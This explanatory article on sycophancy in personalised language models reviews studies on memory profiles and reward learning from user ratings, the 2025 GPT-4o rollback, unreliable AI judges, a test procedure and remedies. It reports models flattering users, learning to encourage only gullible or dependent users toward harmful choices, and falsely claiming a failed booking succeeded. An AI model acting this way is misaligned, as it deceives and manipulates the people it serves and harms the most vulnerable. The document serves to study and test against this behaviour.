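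| Model | Sycophantic answers with no context | Change with chat history | Change with memory profile |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 30% | +12 points | +45 points |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 36% | +2 points | +33 points |
| GPT 4.1 Mini | 73% | +4 points | +16 points |
| Llama 4 Scout | 61% | +25 points | No significant change |
| GPT 5.1 | 41% | No significant change | No significant change |

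The profiles came with an instruction to personalise, which may explain part of their effect. Some models also became more agreeable after conversations unrelated to the user, with the rate of agreement rising by 15 points for Llama 4 Scout and 9 for Gemini 2.5 Pro. Part of the increase seen with personalisation therefore has little to do with knowing the user.

Knowing a student's views did matter when the models explained political issues. Students rated on a four-point scale how closely each explanation matched their own views. Chat history made no difference on average, but students rated explanations a quarter to half a point closer to their views when the model had a very accurate picture of those views than when it had none.

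Bhattacharjee and colleagues separated these influences more cleanly. They gave 14 models 3,298 messages from invented people, each written to invite agreement, and counted how often the models agreed when they should have objected. Placing a one-paragraph profile of the person directly before the message raised that rate by an average of 7 percentage points. The increase ranged from 0.3 points for Claude 4.6 Opus to 21.4 for GPT-4o Mini. A profile of somebody else made little difference. When a long conversation about science and coding came between the person's own profile and the message, the rate was only 2.4 points higher than with no context. The same conversation without a profile slightly lowered the rate.

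Memory software can make a model more likely to adopt a user's mistake than the full conversation would, because of what the software leaves out. In *Recalling Too Well*, Bensal, Magnuson and colleagues (2026) simulated conversations in which a user expressed a mistaken belief, then asked models a related question. Among answers that were right without any context, they measured the share that changed to match the user's mistake. For GPT-5.2 on moral questions with a widely accepted answer, the share was 5.7% when the model was given the whole conversation and between 18% and 41% when it was given notes from one of three commercial memory systems. On science and medical questions, the share rose from 1.1% with the whole conversation to between 2.6% and 3.7% with the notes.

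The notes often kept the user's claim and dropped the assistant's objection to it. With a memory system called Mem0, the assistant's objection made little difference, but the switching rate on moral questions fell from 42% to 7% if the user had accepted the correction. But when the user had been right and the model wrong, the stored belief often corrected the model.

*PersistBench* (Pulipaka, Chen and colleagues, 2026) reported a much worse result, a median failure rate of 97% across 18 models, but it used a search program to find combinations of memories and questions that made models fail. The result shows that such combinations make nearly every model fail, but not how often users encounter them.

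### Training on users' approval

Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, showed in a simulation that a model can learn to flatter only the users who respond well to flattery. They trained Llama 3 8B, a small open model, on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from simulated users. In one setting, users told a therapy chatbot about temptations such as drug use. Most rewarded sensible advice, but a few, whose background suggested that they were gullible or overdependent on the chatbot, rewarded encouragement to give in. Even when only 2% of users were in this second group, the model learned to encourage them while behaving properly with the rest.

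This model scored no differently from the original on standard tests of sycophancy and toxicity. Adding safety examples to the training data improved its test scores but did little to reduce the harmful behaviour. Having another model remove harmful conversations from the training data helped in some settings and backfired in others. In a travel-booking task where the booking tool failed, the model learned to claim that it had made the booking when trained without this filter, and to talk users out of the trip when trained with it.

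Real ratings caused trouble the following year. On April 25, 2025, OpenAI finished releasing an update to GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains that the updated model flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. OpenAI began to withdraw the update on April 28.

The update added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, along with newer data and changes to memory. Each change looked beneficial on its own, but OpenAI believes that together they weakened the main reward, which had been limiting sycophancy. It also found that memory made sycophancy worse in some cases, though it had no evidence that this was true in general.

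The update did well in OpenAI's automatic tests, and the small group of users who tried it liked it. Some expert testers felt the model's behaviour was slightly off, but no release test measured sycophancy, and OpenAI went ahead. It has since promised to include such tests and to let problems with a model's behaviour block a release. Its first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, argued that no single default could suit 500 million weekly users. This is a good argument for personalisation, but personalisation could also make a model sycophantic again towards individual users.

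The ChatGPT update seems to have flattered people in general, so it doesn't confirm that real ratings teach a model to pick out vulnerable users. The rise in sycophancy in *PRISM-X* doesn't confirm this either. Newer research studies manipulation with real people instead of simulated users. *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (2026) describes experiments on public policy, finance and health in Britain, the United States and India. They measure how often a model uses manipulative tactics separately from whether people change their beliefs or behaviour, since frequent attempts may fail.

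### Why automated judges are not enough

Developers often have a language model judge answers, because asking people is slow and expensive. But both people and models find it difficult to judge whether an answer suits a particular person. In *Re-Centering Humans in LLM Personalization*, the best AI judge correlated with human ratings at about 0.37, only slightly better than the trained reward models, at 0.3. Agreement among the human raters was only about 0.33.

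Disagreement among the raters explains only part of the poor result. If three raters agree at 0.33, a perfect measure of their shared taste would still correlate at about 0.77 with their average rating. The raters also had to guess what strangers would want, because the personal details came from those strangers' old chats.

People judged 54.6% of the personalised answers to be no better than generic ones. The AI judges gave higher scores. Several of them favoured answers that explicitly mentioned a personal detail, with phrases like "Given your interest in machine learning", but such phrases made almost no difference to people's judgements. Among the five models tested, those that used these phrases most often also tended to reward them most as judges. A developer who uses the same model to write and judge answers may therefore measure little more than the model's bias towards its own style.

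The instructions to a judge can also reward agreement by accident. Bhattacharjee and colleagues asked a model to write a grading guide for "supportiveness", and the guide rewarded answers that "validate their views". A small model trained with that guide agreed inappropriately 6 points more often than one trained with an opposite guide. The researchers tested 20 such values, chosen because they seemed likely to cause this problem, and found an average difference of 3 points.

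AI judges are more reliable when they answer a narrow question. Jain and colleagues' judge only had to decide whether an answer suggested any wrongdoing, and it matched the majority of human raters 81.5% of the time. The grader that Bhattacharjee and colleagues used to detect inappropriate agreement matched people on about 92% of examples. It makes sense to use AI judges for questions like these, and to ask the user whether the answer was good for her.

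### A test procedure

A developer could test a personalised model like this:

1. Collect factual questions with known answers, and advice questions on which sensible people largely agree. Include some in which the user is right, or a model that contradicts everybody will pass. Add questions that should depend on the profile, such as a request for a recipe from a vegetarian, to catch a model that ignores it. *OP-Bench* (2026) also asks about invented memories, to see whether the model pretends to remember them.
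2. Ask each question in the same words under several profiles, under none, and after irrelevant text as long as a profile. Start a new conversation each time, and repeat the run without a profile to see how much answers vary anyway.
3. Count changes in substance separately from changes in tone.
4. Have the actual user rate personalised and ordinary answers, without knowing which is which, at once and again after several weeks.
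5. Report the results for the worst-served users as well as the average.

Substance includes facts, verdicts, recommended actions and warnings. Suppose Maya asks whether a grant covers travel, and the correct answer is "No, it doesn't". Replying "I'm afraid it doesn't, which is frustrating after all your planning" changes only the tone. Replying "It may do, if you explain why you need to go" changes the substance. Leaving out a deadline she would have wanted to know about also changes the substance. The judge should compare answers without seeing the profile, and people should check a sample of its decisions.

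Later ratings can reveal mistakes that users don't notice at first. Maya might give "Yes, send it" full marks today but far fewer after the committee returns her report. The Decoder's *OpenAI rolls back ChatGPT model update after complaints about tone* reported that OpenAI admitted giving too much weight to short-term feedback. Delayed ratings have faults too, because people forget, drop out of the study, or blame good advice for bad luck. Randomly choosing which questions get a personalised answer helps, because luck should then affect personalised and non-personalised answers equally.

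An average can hide serious harm to a few people. Suppose a model gives harmful advice in 60% of conversations with a vulnerable 2% of users and in 1% of conversations with everyone else. The overall rate is only 2.2%. A random sample of 50 users has a 36% chance of including none of the vulnerable group, so the developer should deliberately include profiles that suggest loneliness, dependence or poor judgement. Some users will also get poor results by chance, so the developer can use half of the questions to find the users who do badly and the other half to check whether they still do.

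### An example with 200 questions and five profiles

Suppose a model answers 200 factual questions without a profile and gets 180 right. The developer asks all 200 again without a profile, then with each of five profiles. These invented results compare each repeat run with the first.

| Run | Right answers that became wrong | Wrong answers that became right | Total right |
|---|---|---|---|
| No profile, repeated | 8 | 8 | 180 |
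| Profile A | 9 | 7 | 178 |
| Profile B | 7 | 8 | 181 |
| Profile C | 10 | 8 | 178 |
| Profile D | 8 | 9 | 181 |
| Profile E | 26 | 6 | 160 |

In the repeated run, 16 answers changed between right and wrong only because of the model's ordinary variation. Real models vary too. In tests by Bensal and colleagues, GPT-5.2 lost about 2% of its right answers on science and medical questions without any added context. A developer would therefore be mistaken to count all 10 answers lost under Profile C as harm from personalisation.

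If a profile has no effect, each changed answer is equally likely to have changed for better or worse, like a coin toss. Under Profile C, 10 of the 18 changes were for the worse, and a fair coin gives at least 10 heads in 18 tosses about 41% of the time. Under Profile E, 26 of the 32 changes were for the worse, and a fair coin gives at least 26 heads in 32 tosses only about once in 3,700 attempts. With five profiles, the chance that at least one would look this bad by luck is at most five times higher, or about 1 in 750. Profile E almost certainly made the model less accurate. Averaged over all five profiles, accuracy fell only from 90% to 87.8%, which might have seemed too small a drop to investigate.

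The developer still needs to find out whether the model was flattering the user or was distracted by the extra text. Suppose 19 of the 26 new errors repeat a mistaken belief recorded in Profile E, while only 2 of the 8 errors in the repeated run match that belief. By the measure Bensal and colleagues used, the switching rate is 19 out of 180, or 10.6%, compared with 1.1% from ordinary variation, which points to sycophancy. If the new errors were unrelated to the user's beliefs, and irrelevant text of the same length caused just as many, distraction would be the better explanation.

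A single run can miss smaller effects. If a profile changed 12 answers for the worse and 8 for the better, chance alone would produce a result at least that bad about a quarter of the time. Asking every question ten times with each profile and ten times with no profile would take 12,000 answers, but it would give a much better estimate of how often the model gets each question right. The developer should then test any profile that appears to make answers worse on new questions.

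### Remedies and their costs

One remedy is a fixed rule that a user's beliefs and preferences can't affect factual claims. The system could answer without the profile, then use the profile to adjust the length and tone, and check that the claims haven't changed. This takes more time and computing power. The rule also needs exceptions for facts about the user. If Maya asks whether she can take a painkiller, the answer should take her kidney disease into account, but not her belief that doctors exaggerate side effects. Software won't always be able to distinguish facts about a user from the user's beliefs.

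In *When Personalization Misleads*, Sun, Zhan and colleagues (2026) tried to detect inside the model when a user's profile was distorting a factual answer. In one test of Llama 3.1 8B, factual accuracy with a profile was 17%. Removing the profile's influence whenever the detector found a problem raised this to 81%, but accuracy on questions that needed the profile fell from 47% to 38%. A gentler version, which removed the influence only in the riskiest cases and adjusted it in others, scored 75% on factual questions and 46% on those that needed the profile. These methods need access to the model's internal calculations, so a company that rents its model usually can't use them.

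Memory systems can store the assistant's corrections along with the user's claims. Bensal and colleagues found that including the assistant's replies in memory, or summarising the whole conversation, reduced sycophancy without making the system worse at recalling facts. But fuller memories take up more of the prompt and keep more of what the user said.

Shapira and colleagues propose penalising a model during training when it agrees with a user's false beliefs. This requires software that can reliably recognise both agreement and falsehood, and the model might learn to exploit the software's errors, for example by hinting at agreement without stating it. In advice and politics, where it is often unclear whether the user is wrong, the penalty could also teach the model to argue with users for no good reason.

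A visible switch could show users how the model would answer without personalisation. It should turn off saved memories and inferred traits as well as the written profile, and sit beside the answer, because few users will search the settings mid-conversation. Jain and colleagues also suggest showing which memories influenced an answer. But a user who enjoys being told she is right has little reason to press the switch, and the unpersonalised answer may be sycophantic too. Without any context, the five models in Jain and colleagues' study failed to suggest any wrongdoing in 30% to 73% of cases.

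The system could instead generate both answers and alert the user when they differ in substance. This would roughly double the computation needed for each answer, and people would learn to ignore frequent alerts. A developer could limit the comparison to questions about health, money, law and serious personal conflicts, although the system would sometimes fail to recognise these questions.
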